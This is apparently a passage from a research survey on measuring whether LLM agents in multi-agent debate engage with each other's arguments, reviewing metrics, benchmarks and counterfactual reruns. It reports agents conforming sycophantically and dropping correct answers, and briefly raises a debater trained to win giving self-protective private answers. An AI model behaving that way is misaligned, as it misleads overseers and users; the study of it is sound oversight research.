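Wang and Yang tested groups of three agents on two sets of medical questions, MedQA and MedThink-Bench. In standard debate, agents read each other's answers once and revised their own. The researchers also tried a stricter format, the Grounded Debate Protocol, in which each agent had to state specific claims and name a medical fact supporting each one. In the debate round, each agent also had to say whether it agreed with, disagreed with or wanted to extend a particular claim by another agent, and had to support any disagreement with a fact. The figures are for the model Qwen 2.5.

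| Format and questions | Contradiction rate before and after debate | Similarity before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, MedQA | 10.4% to 3.5% | 0.801 to 0.787 |
| Standard, MedThink-Bench | 14.4% to 5.4% | 0.801 to 0.769 |
| Grounded, MedQA | 11.7% to 9.8% | 0.835 to 0.912 |
| Grounded, MedThink-Bench | 13.7% to 12.7% | 0.836 to 0.914 |

In standard debate, agents contradicted each other less often, but their reasoning also became less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They think agents deleted the steps that clashed without replacing them with shared ones, or adopted an answer without the reasoning behind it. On MedThink-Bench, where experts had listed the points that good reasoning should include, the share of these points covered was 8.6 percentage points lower in standard debate than in independent answers. This resembles the loss of facts in DelibTrace.

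The apparent fall in contradictions after standard debate could come from losing difficult questions. About 15% of questions no longer had two agents with the same answer, so they dropped out of the calculation, and these were probably the harder ones. When Wang and Yang made the extreme assumption that every missing question was a complete contradiction, the rate was higher than among agents that had never debated.

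Lower similarity can be a good sign. Two doctors who support a diagnosis with different pieces of good evidence give a better reason to believe it than two who repeat the same evidence, but CARA would score the first pair lower. The two sides in a judged debate ought to reason differently, so CARA would make more sense for comparing judges on a panel.

The stricter format is more directly useful because it makes each reply name the claim it answers, so a program could list the claims that nobody has addressed. The format may also make disagreements explicit. Among the 50 least similar sets of correct answers, the number with contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench. But some of the large rise in similarity is to be expected, because agents have to restate each other's claims. Removing the format's labels from the text made little difference, but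 the restated claims remained.

Better alignment did not produce better answers either. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with Qwen and 6 points in a smaller test with Llama, though neither change was statistically significant. Medical annotators' ratings of 50 pairs of agents correlated only weakly with CARA (0.26).

### Whether an objection hits the real flaw

None of these measures shows whether an objection is correct. Checking that requires arguments whose errors are already known. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled *FindTheFlaws*, five sets of long answers in which experts had marked the mistakes. They point out that most research on debate checks only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. A judge may reject a bad solution because of a mistaken objection, and there is little reason to expect verdicts reached this way to stay correct on harder problems.

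The five sets cover different kinds of mistake:

- In 95 problems from mathematics, science and finance, GPT-4 put an error into a correct solution with numbered steps, and the researchers checked where it was.
- For 191 graduate-level science questions, experts, most of them with doctorates, prepared flawed solutions meant to deceive a non-expert who could search the internet. They recorded the step with the first error.
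- For 319 medical questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, two clinicians assessed its reasoning. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.
- In 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, at least two specialists reviewed every sentence.
- For 648 programming problems, about half with a bug in the proposed solution, programmers also assessed arguments for and against that solution.

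In the programming set, arguments for the correct verdict were often flawed. GPT-4 had written one for every solution, saying either that the code worked or that it did not, and the programmers found problems in 323 of the 648. A study that scored only verdicts would have counted those 323 arguments as successes.

These sets allow much stricter scoring of critics. In the 20-step argument about the bridge, the critic would get credit only for explaining what is wrong with step 13, the false one. Suppose a judge rejects 80 out of 100 flawed solutions, but the critic found the marked error in only 50. Then in at least 30 cases the judge reached the right verdict even though the critic missed the error.

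Researchers also have to test the critic on correct solutions, because a critic that attacks every step will always hit the flawed one. Knowing where the error is also helps them assess the next turn. If the critic has identified step 13, they can check whether the proposer corrects it, defends it with a new false claim, or changes the subject. With only a general responsiveness score, it would be hard to distinguish the last two from an honest defence.

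Experts do not always agree about what counts as a flaw. In the arguments about surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, but only one objected to another 479. The researchers labelled the 479 ambiguous, and it would be unfair to mark a critic wrong for raising or ignoring them. The sets with numbered steps are cleaner, but a mistake that someone inserts on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one a strong model makes by itself. Newer models may also have seen these public examples during training.

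### Advice addressed to one agent

Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, tried to increase engagement and then measured whether the answers improved. In standard collaborative debate, no agent is assigned to examine any particular answer. A correct agent may give in to a majority, and an agent that made a mistake may never learn where the mistake is.

The TrueMAD method adds a step before each revision, in which every agent writes to every other agent about that agent's current answer. An agent can support the reasoning, point out an error, suggest an improvement or ask a question. With four agents, this makes 12 messages per revision. Each agent then reads the answers and the three messages addressed to it, and decides what to change. The debate had five rounds, and the agents answered independently in the first.

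Bao and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 90 competition mathematics problems from AIME, the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and 200 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. They had a separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score every reply from 1 to 10 for what they call rebuttal precision. To score high, a reply must address a specific argument, locate its error, explain the error, and show how it affects the conclusion. Replies that only agree, disagree or summarize in general terms score low.

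They also included a version without the extra messages, in which they prompted agents to evaluate the other answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions. Each table cell gives rebuttal precision, followed by the share of agents that ended with the right answer.

| Version | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 3.16; 29.8% | 3.86; 54.1% | 3.84; 77.9% |
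| Stronger prompt only | 3.41; 30.4% | 4.53; 55.3% | 4.99; 78.0% |
| One-to-one advice | 3.82; 35.4% | 4.86; 58.0% | 5.42; 79.3% |

One-to-one advice raised accuracy by an average of 3.62 percentage points, and the accuracy of the group's majority answer by 3.52 points. Rebuttal precision also rose on all three sets, but the TruthfulQA result (middle row) is a reason not to rely on that score. There, the stronger prompt produced most of the increase in rebuttal precision but barely changed accuracy. Evidently, a prompt can get agents to write more precise-looking rebuttals without correcting many more mistakes. Bao and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, and the rubric deliberately leaves out whether the answer is right.

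Their other main measure follows what happens to right and wrong answers between rounds. It is the ratio

P(wrong → right) / P(right → wrong).

The ratio divides the chance that an agent with a wrong answer corrects it by the chance that an agent with a right answer changes it to a wrong one. In standard debate on AIME, the ratio was 0.85, so agents were slightly more likely to lose a right answer than to correct a wrong one. With one-to-one advice, the ratio rose to 1.96 on AIME, from 1.28 to 1.65 on GPQA-Diamond, and from 4.31 to 4.81 on TruthfulQA.

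Debate can raise accuracy even when the ratio is below 1, because if most agents are wrong, there are more answers to correct than to spoil. Accuracy rises in a round whenever the ratio is greater than the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. With 30% of answers right, as on AIME, the break-even point is 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. With 78% right, as on TruthfulQA, it is about 3.5. The ratio is useful for comparing two methods on the same questions, but comparing it across different sets of questions would be misleading.

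Advice helped most on questions that at least half of the agents first got wrong, where it raised accuracy by an average of 7.1 percentage points. When only one agent had the right answer on AIME, the chance that at least two had it in the next round rose from 25% to 55%. The method also improved AIME accuracy with two other models, by 4.4 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.7 points with Qwen3-32B.

Since TrueMAD makes many more calls to the model than standard debate, extra computation might explain the gains. Bao and colleagues ran two controls with the same number of calls. In one, the model wrote 12 general notes about all the answers, and each agent received three at random. In the other, each agent wrote three critiques of its own answer. One-to-one advice led to more accurate answers than either control on every set of questions, by an average of 2.6 points over the general notes and 3.2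 over self-critique. On TruthfulQA, both controls did worse than standard debate.

The general notes could still criticise a particular agent's answer but might reach a different agent, so the comparison with them mainly tests how much it helps to send feedback to the agent it concerns. Self-critique is closer to a no-peer control, although agents in that version could still read each other's answers. Each version also started from its own first-round answers, which could have been better or worse by luck, which is why Bao and colleagues describe the comparison as supporting evidence rather than proof of cause. They do not report the ratio of corrections to spoiled answers for either control, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.85 to 1.96 came from other agents' advice.

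These experiments tested only collaborative debate, so neither the ratio nor the gain in accuracy carries over directly to debaters with assigned sides. The rebuttal rubric is easier to transfer, because it scores what a reply says about a specific argument. The rubric would be worth trying on the solutions in FindTheFlaws, to test whether critics with high scores find the marked errors more often.

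## Measures computed from changes of position

The ratio of corrections to spoiled answers can be computed only when the right answers are known, and debates about politics or city planning may not have right answers. For such debates, *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that need only the position an agent took in each turn and a score for its reasoning. Both are easy to collect for thousands of debates. But the measures mainly show which agents changed position and in which direction, and a researcher has to infer from this whether the agents were answering each other.

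### From principles to formulas

Pitre and colleagues start with eight principles from political theory and economics. Agents should change their views during a debate (monotonicity), do so because of what others argued (responsiveness), and take counterarguments seriously (openness). No single agent should control the discussion (non-domination). Disagreement should not vanish at once (pluralism), and any agreement should come from reasoning rather than pressure or fatigue (conditional convergence). When the debate ends, no agent should want to switch position given where the others stand (stability), and the debate should not have left some agents worse off (agent utility).

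The first principle already favours collaborative debate because it counts a change of view as a good sign, although an agent that was right from the start has no reason to change.

The first six principles lead to four measures of the process. In each round t, agent a takes a stance x(a, t) from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). An LLM coder reads the question, the earlier turns and the agent's message, and gives the reasoning a score q(a, t) between 0 and 1. With A agents and T rounds, engagement is

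engagement = Σ q(a, t) · |x(a, t) − x(a, t − 1)| / [A(T − 1)],

where the sum covers every agent and every round after the first. It is the average size of a position change, multiplied by how well the agent justified it.

For example, three agents might discuss whether cities should ban building on the coast. A charity strongly agrees (2), a city official is neutral (0) and a developer strongly disagrees (−2). In the second round, the charity moves to 1 and the others don't move. If the charity's reasoning scores 0.8, engagement is 0.8 × 1 / 3, or about 0.27.

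Responsiveness depends on whether an agent moved closer to the others. If m is the average stance of the other agents in the previous round, a turn counts as responsive when

|x(a, t) − m| < |x(a, t − 1) − m|.

The official and the developer average −1. The charity was 3 points from that average and is now 2 points away, so its move counts.

To measure influence asymmetry, Pitre and colleagues give an agent credit whenever another agent moves closer to its previous stance. The credit equals the mover's reasoning score. If p(a) is agent a's share of all the credit, then

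asymmetry = 1 − H / log A, with H = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

H is the entropy of the shares. Asymmetry is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. The charity moved closer to both the official and the developer, so each gets 0.8, which is half the credit, and asymmetry is 1 − log 2 / log 3, or about 0.37. The asymmetry would be the same if only the developer's argument had persuaded the charity, because the formula gives credit to every agent in the direction of the move.

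Balance is meant to be high when a group converges gradually. Let D be the total fall in the standard deviation of the stances over the debate, d the largest fall in a single round, and V the number of times the group switches between converging and diverging. Then

balance = [1 − d / (D + ε)] · [1 − V / (T − 2)],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula needs at least three rounds, since T − 2 is zero when there are two. This matters because the debates stopped as soon as the agents agreed, which could happen in the second round.

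Suppose the three agents have a third round in which nobody moves. All the convergence then happened in one step, so d equals D and balance is about 0, the score for a premature collapse, even though the agents' positions still range from 1 to −2. A group that converges in equal steps over five rounds scores only 0.75, while a group in which nobody moves scores 1.

The measures also give odd results when the official moves and the charity does not. If the charity's argument persuades the official to move from 0 to 1, the official moves away from the other two's average position of 0. The table compares this case with the original one and with a debate in which nobody moves.

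| What happens in round two | Engagement | Counts as responsive? | Asymmetry | Balance if round three changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity moves from 2 to 1 | 0.27 | Yes | 0.37 | 0 |
| The official moves from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody moves | 0 | No | Undefined | 1 |

The official's move therefore counts as unresponsive and as a sign that the charity dominates the debate, although it is quite ordinary in a debate for one speaker to persuade a neutral listener.

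### How the measures performed

Pitre and colleagues tested the measures on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 14B, all from 2024. Some agents represented organisations in Miami and were based on interviews about city planning. Others played American politicians, such as Bernie Sanders and Tim Scott, and debated political statements. A third set answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, in roles such as sceptic or verifier. The agents had up to five rounds and were told to work towards a shared answer while staying faithful to their roles.

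The first test was to disrupt debates deliberately and see which score fell. Telling GPT-4o agents never to change position reduced engagement by 81%, and telling them to ignore each other reduced responsiveness by 79%. Instructions that let one agent dominate mostly affected the asymmetry score, and early agreement mostly affected balance.

This shows that the scores do not all measure the same thing, but some of the smaller figures are puzzling. When agents refused to change position, they couldn't move closer to the group, so responsiveness should have fallen about as much as engagement, but it fell by only 18%. Balance should have risen, since it is perfect when nobody moves, but it fell by 22%.

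Part of the explanation may be that responsiveness has two definitions. One of the paper's diagrams describes it as the percentage of position changes that go towards the other agents, which need not fall when changes become rarer. But the average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 in the political debates would then mean that few changes went towards the group, and they make more sense as a share of all turns. A developer would have to settle which definition applies before using the measure, because the coastal example scores 1 as a share of changes and 1/3 as a share of all turns.

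The next test compared the scores with human preferences. Three annotators read 60 pairs of debates about city planning and 60 about politics, and chose the debate in each pair with the better deliberation. For MMLU-Pro, Pitre and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each score and whether the final answer was right. The ranges cover the three models and a mixed group.

| Signal | Agreement with human preference (chance = 0.50) | Correlation with a correct answer |
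|---|---|---|
| Four process measures combined | 0.70–0.75 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Responsiveness alone | 0.67–0.73 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Engagement alone | 0.61–0.68 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Single rating by a language model | 0.56–0.63 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Whether the agents agreed | 0.51–0.57 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Length of the debate in tokens | 0.48–0.53 | 0.10–0.13 |

The combined measures did better than a single LLM rating in every comparison. With 60 pairs, each preference figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any one gap. However, annotators had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are close to what the measures are supposed to capture. The test therefore shows that the formulas partly match people's idea of these qualities, but not that people would have preferred the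 same debates without being told what to look for.

The result most relevant to oversight comes from MMLU-Pro debates in which most agents started with the wrong answer. Of these debates, 74% of those with high process scores ended with the right answer, compared with 40% of those with low scores. Some of this difference is built into the measures, because on multiple-choice questions the engagement measure counts changes of answer, and a group with a wrong majority can hardly recover unless an agent changes its answer. A stricter test would compare debates with the same number of changes and check whether the scores predict which changes were corrections. Accuracy also levelled off or fell when some of the scores were very high, so developers should not simply train agents to maximise them.

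### Moving towards the group

In the coastal example, the charity might have moved from 2 to 1 without reading the others. If its reasoning score stayed at 0.8, every measure would be the same. The reasoning score is the only part of the framework that depends on what the agents wrote, and a coder could lower the charity's score for ignoring earlier arguments. But a lower score would not change the direction of the move or the asymmetry score, because when only one agent moves, its reasoning score cancels out of the shares.

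Models often change their answers spontaneously. Hao and colleagues found that in 55% of the cases where a model changed its answer after seeing other agents' answers, it also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new one. The formulas cannot separate influence from spontaneous change without a control in which the model reconsiders alone. The problem is worst when all the agents share a leaning. Jang and colleagues' agents drifted to nearly the same positions whether or not they could read each other, and the formulas would count an agent as responsive even if it drifted towards the others' positions on its own.

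Even when the others did cause the move, the agent may have just conformed. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) treat much the same behaviour as a fault. They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task, for instance when an agent gives up a right answer to match its peers. In the test by Pitre and colleagues, agents instructed to agree without evidence scored only 31% lower than usual on responsiveness.

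The multiple-choice version of responsiveness makes this worse. An agent counts as responsive if it switches to an answer with more support among the other agents than its old answer. Suppose two of three agents choose A and the third chooses B, the correct answer. If the third agent gives in and switches to A, it counts as responsive, because both other agents support A. If one of the first two is persuaded and switches to B, it does not count, because the other two agents are split between A and B.

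The same is true in larger groups if support is counted from the previous round, as it is on the five-point scale. An agent that leaves a majority always leaves at least as many supporters behind as it joins, so its move never counts. The first agent to break with a wrong majority is often the one that matters most, but it looks unresponsive, and only the agents that follow later get credit.

Multiplying by the reasoning score is supposed to filter out changes without a good justification, but agents may write the justification after they decide. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Among cases where an agent changed its answer, the table shows how many of these early answers already matched the agent's later answer.

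| Model | After reading other agents | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

These agents had read the others' reasons, so a good argument may well have persuaded them. But a score for the reasoning they wrote afterwards is weak evidence of what changed their answer. All three models are small, and larger ones that reason at length before answering might behave differently.

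### Measures that use the right answer

Yao and colleagues look at debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. Their disagreement collapse rate is

DCR = (such debates that do not end with every agent right) / (all such debates).

With two copies of Llama 3.3 70B and no judge, the collapse rate was 86% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. With three copies, it was 49%. The word "collapse" is misleading because the count includes debates that end in disagreement. For example, a debate counts as collapsed if the agent with the right answer resists every bad argument and the other agent keeps its wrong answer.

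A second measure, the negative agreement rate, is meant to show how often an agent abandons a right answer. The printed formula instead divides the number of rounds that end with no agent having the right answer by the number that begin with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. If two of three agents are right and one of them switches to a wrong answer, the formula does not count the switch.

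When a judge decides, the collapse rate becomes the share of these disagreements in which the judge picks a wrong answer. It was 46% for two copies of Qwen3 32B on MMLU-Pro, with the same model as judge. This version makes sense for judged debate, but it measures the accuracy of the verdict, not whether the debaters answered each other.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that models in collaborative debate often switched from right to wrong answers, and that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

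### Breaking with a wrong majority in logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses puzzles in which every step has a known answer. Each puzzle has several players, who can be knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, or spies, who can do either. The agents have to work out each player's role from the players' statements, such as "Violet and I have the same role".

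Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The agents then discussed the players one at a time, and after each discussion every agent could change its answer for that player. Researchers can therefore record each agent's position before and after the discussion of one question, and check whether any change was right.

Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less often, with rates of 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the teams. These corrections were rare, but they had the strongest positive association of any kind of change with the final share of players whose roles were identified correctly. The multiple-choice responsiveness score excludes them.

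Wu and colleagues attribute the low correction rates to pressure from the majority. This may be part of the explanation, but majorities also tend to be wrong about the hardest players, and an agent would have trouble correcting those mistakes even on its own. The comparison does not separate the effect of pressure from the effect of difficulty.

They also asked whether agents changed their minds for good reasons. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated each argument from 1 to 4, and an agent counted as rational if it followed an argument rated 3 or 4, whether its own or another agent's. Rational agents ended up right more than 90% of the time, and irrational ones mostly less than 55%. This measures responsiveness better than the direction of a move does, because it connects the change to a particular argument. But in a logic puzzle, a sound argument nearly always leads to the right answer, so agents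 that follow sound arguments will be right almost by definition. An agent can also count as rational by following its own good argument and ignoring everyone else.

The average agent solved 35% of four-player puzzles before the debate and 77% after it. For eight-player puzzles, accuracy rose from 23% to 45%. The researchers varied six things, including team size, discussion order and whether agents could see each other's confidence, but they did not vary whether agents could read each other's arguments. Going through a puzzle one player at a time is a good way to solve it alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from debate.

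The design would be useful for judged debate because an experimenter could have a debater defend a solution with one wrong role and see whether the opponent attacks that role. This would work even if the opponent never changed position.

### Stance entropy

Other researchers measure only how divided a group is. If p(i) is the share of agents that choose option i, the stance entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

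The entropy of agents' positions is 1 when two agents take opposite sides and 2 when four agents give four different answers. Wan and colleagues used entropy to show that discussions between language models are much less divided than real discussions on social media.

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) use it to decide when a collaborative debate should stop. The debate ends when entropy falls below

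θ = Hmax · (1 − e^(−0.14n)),

where n is the number of agents and Hmax is the entropy when every option is equally popular. They chose the value 0.14 because it gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions with four options.

The threshold rises with the number of agents. With three agents and four options it is 0.69. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree. With seven agents the threshold is 1.25, so the debate can stop at a four-to-three split, which has an entropy of 0.99. On questions with ten options, the threshold for seven agents is 2.08. A 2–2–2–1 split has an entropy of 1.95, so the debate can stop even though no answer has a majority.

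The entropy rule works fairly well for saving computation. With seven copies of Phi-4-mini on MMLU-Pro, it reached 45.0% accuracy using about 3,150 tokens per question, compared with 43.2% and 4,800 tokens for stopping at the first majority. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was nearly the same under both rules, and the entropy rule used about 29% fewer tokens. Each set had only 100 questions, so the differences in accuracy could be noise.

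Entropy would be a poor measure of engagement, and Bilgin and colleagues do not present it as one. It falls in the same way whether agents persuade each other, copy each other or reach the same answer separately. Low entropy is also not a reliable sign of a good answer. Batra and colleagues found that debate produced unanimous wrong answers more often than reconsidering alone did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model.

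### Debaters that keep their side

All these measures fail in a judged debate with assigned sides. The table gives the scores for any debate of three or more rounds in which one debater always holds 2, the other always holds −2, and one of them is right.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 |
| Responsiveness | 0 |
| Influence asymmetry | Undefined, because nobody gets any credit |
| Balance | 1 |
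| Disagreement collapse rate without a judge | 100% |
| Stance entropy | 1 |

In the dispute over the letter, the scores would be the same whether A answered the point about Milbrook with the 1859 newspaper or both debaters read out their opening speeches three times. Averaging the measures would not help, since none varies. The formulas therefore cannot be used unchanged for most debates in oversight research, though this is not a flaw in the framework, which Pitre and colleagues designed for groups looking for a shared position.

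Models that are free to change position may not do so either. The committees Qian studied, which used newer models including GPT-5.6, switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. On the multiple-choice version of the formula, engagement could not exceed about 0.05. Qian then privately instructed one member to oppose what the other had just argued. The share of listeners who reported disagreeing rose from 26% to 76%, but the share who changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

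These committees started from the models' own answers. Jang and colleagues' agents, which played fictional citizens, changed sides far more often. A model may give up a role it was assigned more easily than an answer it chose. If so, how often agents change sides would depend heavily on how the experimenter set them up.

An agent can also change its reasons but keep its answer. In one of Qian's debates, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. GPT-5.6 Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its explanation but kept its answer, so its engagement score would be 0.

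Qian could detect some changes of this kind by asking a model to rate, from 1 to 7, how far it still agreed with its own earlier statement. Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.76 after neutral filler text and 5.54 after an argument from a member instructed to oppose it. Inkling's rating fell only slightly, from 6.99 to 6.79.

The same approach could work for debaters with assigned sides if the questions concerned single claims. Before and after reading B's objection, A could privately rate how strongly the letterhead supports a date of 1862. The ratings would show a fall from 90% to 10% even though A still had to argue that the letter is genuine. Private questions can also detect shifts that the transcript doesn't show. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study of agents trying to persuade each other about policy, found that persuaded agents rarely stated in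 their posts the shifts that separate questions detected. But a debater trained to win might learn to give private answers that protect its case, so the ratings would need checking against its next speech.

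## Testing whether the other side's words made the difference

If debater A drops a claim after reading B's objection, the objection may be the reason, or A may just have written a different speech the second time. A researcher can settle this with a counterfactual test, running A's turn again with the same question, instructions and earlier speeches but with B's objection removed or replaced, and checking whether the reply changes. Comparing A's speeches before and after the objection can't settle it, because they could differ under either explanation.

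Such tests are much easier with language models than with people. People can't forget an objection on demand, so researchers who study them have to compare different people. A model can reply at the same point in a debate hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier attempts.

### What to put in place of the message

Models choose their words partly at random, so two replies to the same message will differ anyway. Let D(a, b) be the average difference between a reply to message a and a reply to message b, each from a separate run. The effect of the real message m compared with a substitute s is then

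effect = D(m, s) − ½ [D(m, m) + D(s, s)].

The part in brackets measures how much replies vary when the message stays the same. Subtracting it keeps a model that writes erratically from looking highly responsive. The difference can be anything the researcher can measure, for example 1 if two replies give different answers and 0 if they give the same one.

What the test shows depends on the substitute.

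| What A reads instead of B's message | What a change in A's reply shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The message had some effect, perhaps only by making the prompt longer |
| Filler of the same length | Something besides its length mattered |
| A speech about another question | Its relevance to this question mattered |
| B's answer without the reasons | The reasons added something to the answer |
| A different objection to the same argument | This particular objection mattered |

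Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used two of these substitutes in collaborative debate. Over three rounds, teams of ten identical agents solved arithmetic word problems with awkwardly large numbers. In one version the agents read each other's reasoning, in another they read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third they saw only their own previous answer. The figures are the share of problems on which the team's vote was right.

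| Model | Real peer reasoning | Reasoning about other problems | No peer messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |

Ministral did 27.6 percentage points worse with real peer reasoning than with none. It also did 17 points worse when given irrelevant text instead, so most of the drop seems to have come from the longer prompt. A researcher who had only removed the messages would have attributed the whole drop to the peers' arguments.

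With Qwen, relevant reasoning led to fewer right answers than irrelevant reasoning, but the agents did not ignore it. On average, 83.5% of a team agreed on one answer after reading real peer reasoning, compared with 71.4% after reading reasoning about other problems. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of engagement, because agents can respond to each other without becoming more accurate. The irrelevant text was also coherent mathematics, so it may have contained some useful methods.

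### Answers that change with no peer information

Hao and colleagues built their whole study around matched reruns. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. The copies disagreed on 1,040 of the questions used for the next step, which gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

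- In self-reflection, the agent saw its own previous answer and an instruction to reconsider.
- In the stance-only condition, it also saw the other four agents' answers.
- In the full-reasoning condition, it saw their answers and their reasoning.

The researchers say that an agent shows strict conformity if it keeps its answer in self-reflection but switches to another agent's answer in the stance-only condition. They divide the number of such cases by the number of agents that were stable in self-reflection:

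strict-conformity rate = 960 / 3,277 = 29.3%.

The table divides all 5,200 pairs by what the agent did, and shows whether the changes were improvements.

| Behaviour | Pairs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peer information | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |
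| Other patterns | 143 | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |

The first row contains 37% of all pairs. In the stance-only condition, 47% of answers changed. A study without the control might have attributed all of these changes to the peers.

The 487 changes in the third row look most like engagement, because the other agents' answers alone had not moved these agents but the other agents' reasons did. Responding to reasons did not reliably lead them to the right answer, though. Only 146 of the changes were corrections, while 166 were new errors and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another. The small excess of new errors over corrections could easily be chance.

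The control has a weakness, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. An agent that kept its answer by chance might have changed it on a second try. If it changed by chance in the stance-only condition instead, it would often switch to a peer's answer, because the peers were copies of the same model and had probably given the answers it was likely to choose. The 29.3% could therefore be too high. Hao and colleagues point out an error that lowers the figure, since an agent that changes by chance when alone can't count as conforming even if its peers would have persuaded it.

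The wording of the control also matters. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the researchers asked it to answer again and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider. The instruction therefore has to be the same with and without peers.

Other models behaved very differently. In self-reflection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed only 48%, so subtracting the self-reflection rate would give peers a negative effect. Perhaps seeing those answers made Qwen3-Plus more likely to keep its own, which is also an influence, but one that a count of changes would miss.

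Whether peers help depends heavily on how many of them have the right answer. Of the stable agents that started with a wrong answer, 49% had no peer with the right one. The researchers also constructed sets of four peer answers for 250 agents that had started wrong. Accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. These agents saw no reasoning, so they could rely on little besides their own knowledge and how many peers gave each answer.

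Exchanging full reasoning raised individual agents' accuracy on the disputed questions to 45.9%, from 42.2% in self-reflection. But the group's majority answer was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions, because exchanging reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. Individual accuracy could rise without improving majority accuracy if many of the newly correct agents were in groups whose majority was already right.

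Full reasoning used 57% more tokens, about 7,000 per question compared with 4,500. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is 0.59 points either way. This corresponds to about 2.8 points on the disputed questions, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

### What voting already explains

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that most of the gain from collaborative debate does not come from the exchange. Unlike asking one model, collaborative debate has several agents answer and read each other's responses. A majority vote on their first answers still uses several agents but removes the exchange. The researchers compared votes among five agents with nine versions of debate on seven sets of questions, and the figures are averages over those sets.

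| Model | Single agent | Best version of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, the vote led overall only because of two sets of mathematics problems. On the other five sets, the same version of debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote led both overall and on those five sets. Debate and voting also had similar scores in a test with three GPT-4 agents.

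Choi and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of debate beating a vote came from scoring errors. On one set of word problems, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% when an earlier study's program extracted the answers from the responses. When Choi and colleagues had agents write their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. Each agent has a weight α(k) for every possible answer k, and the weights add up to S. The agent gives answer k with probability α(k)/S. When it reads n answers, including its own, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. Let p be the agent's probability of giving the right answer and c the number of right answers it reads. Its new probability is

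p′ = (pS + c) / (S + n).

If the agents it reads are also right with an average probability of p, it should expect to read np right answers, so

E[p′] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

Reading the other answers leaves the agent, on average, exactly as likely to be right as before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The condition holds when all agents are identical and read each other.

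Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If all five answer correctly, each agent's probability of being right rises to 80%, and if none does, it falls to 30%. The average over all possible outcomes is still 60%. An immediate vote would be right 68% of the time, but a vote after one round of debate would be right only 67% of the time, because the agents now share the same evidence and tend to be wrong together.

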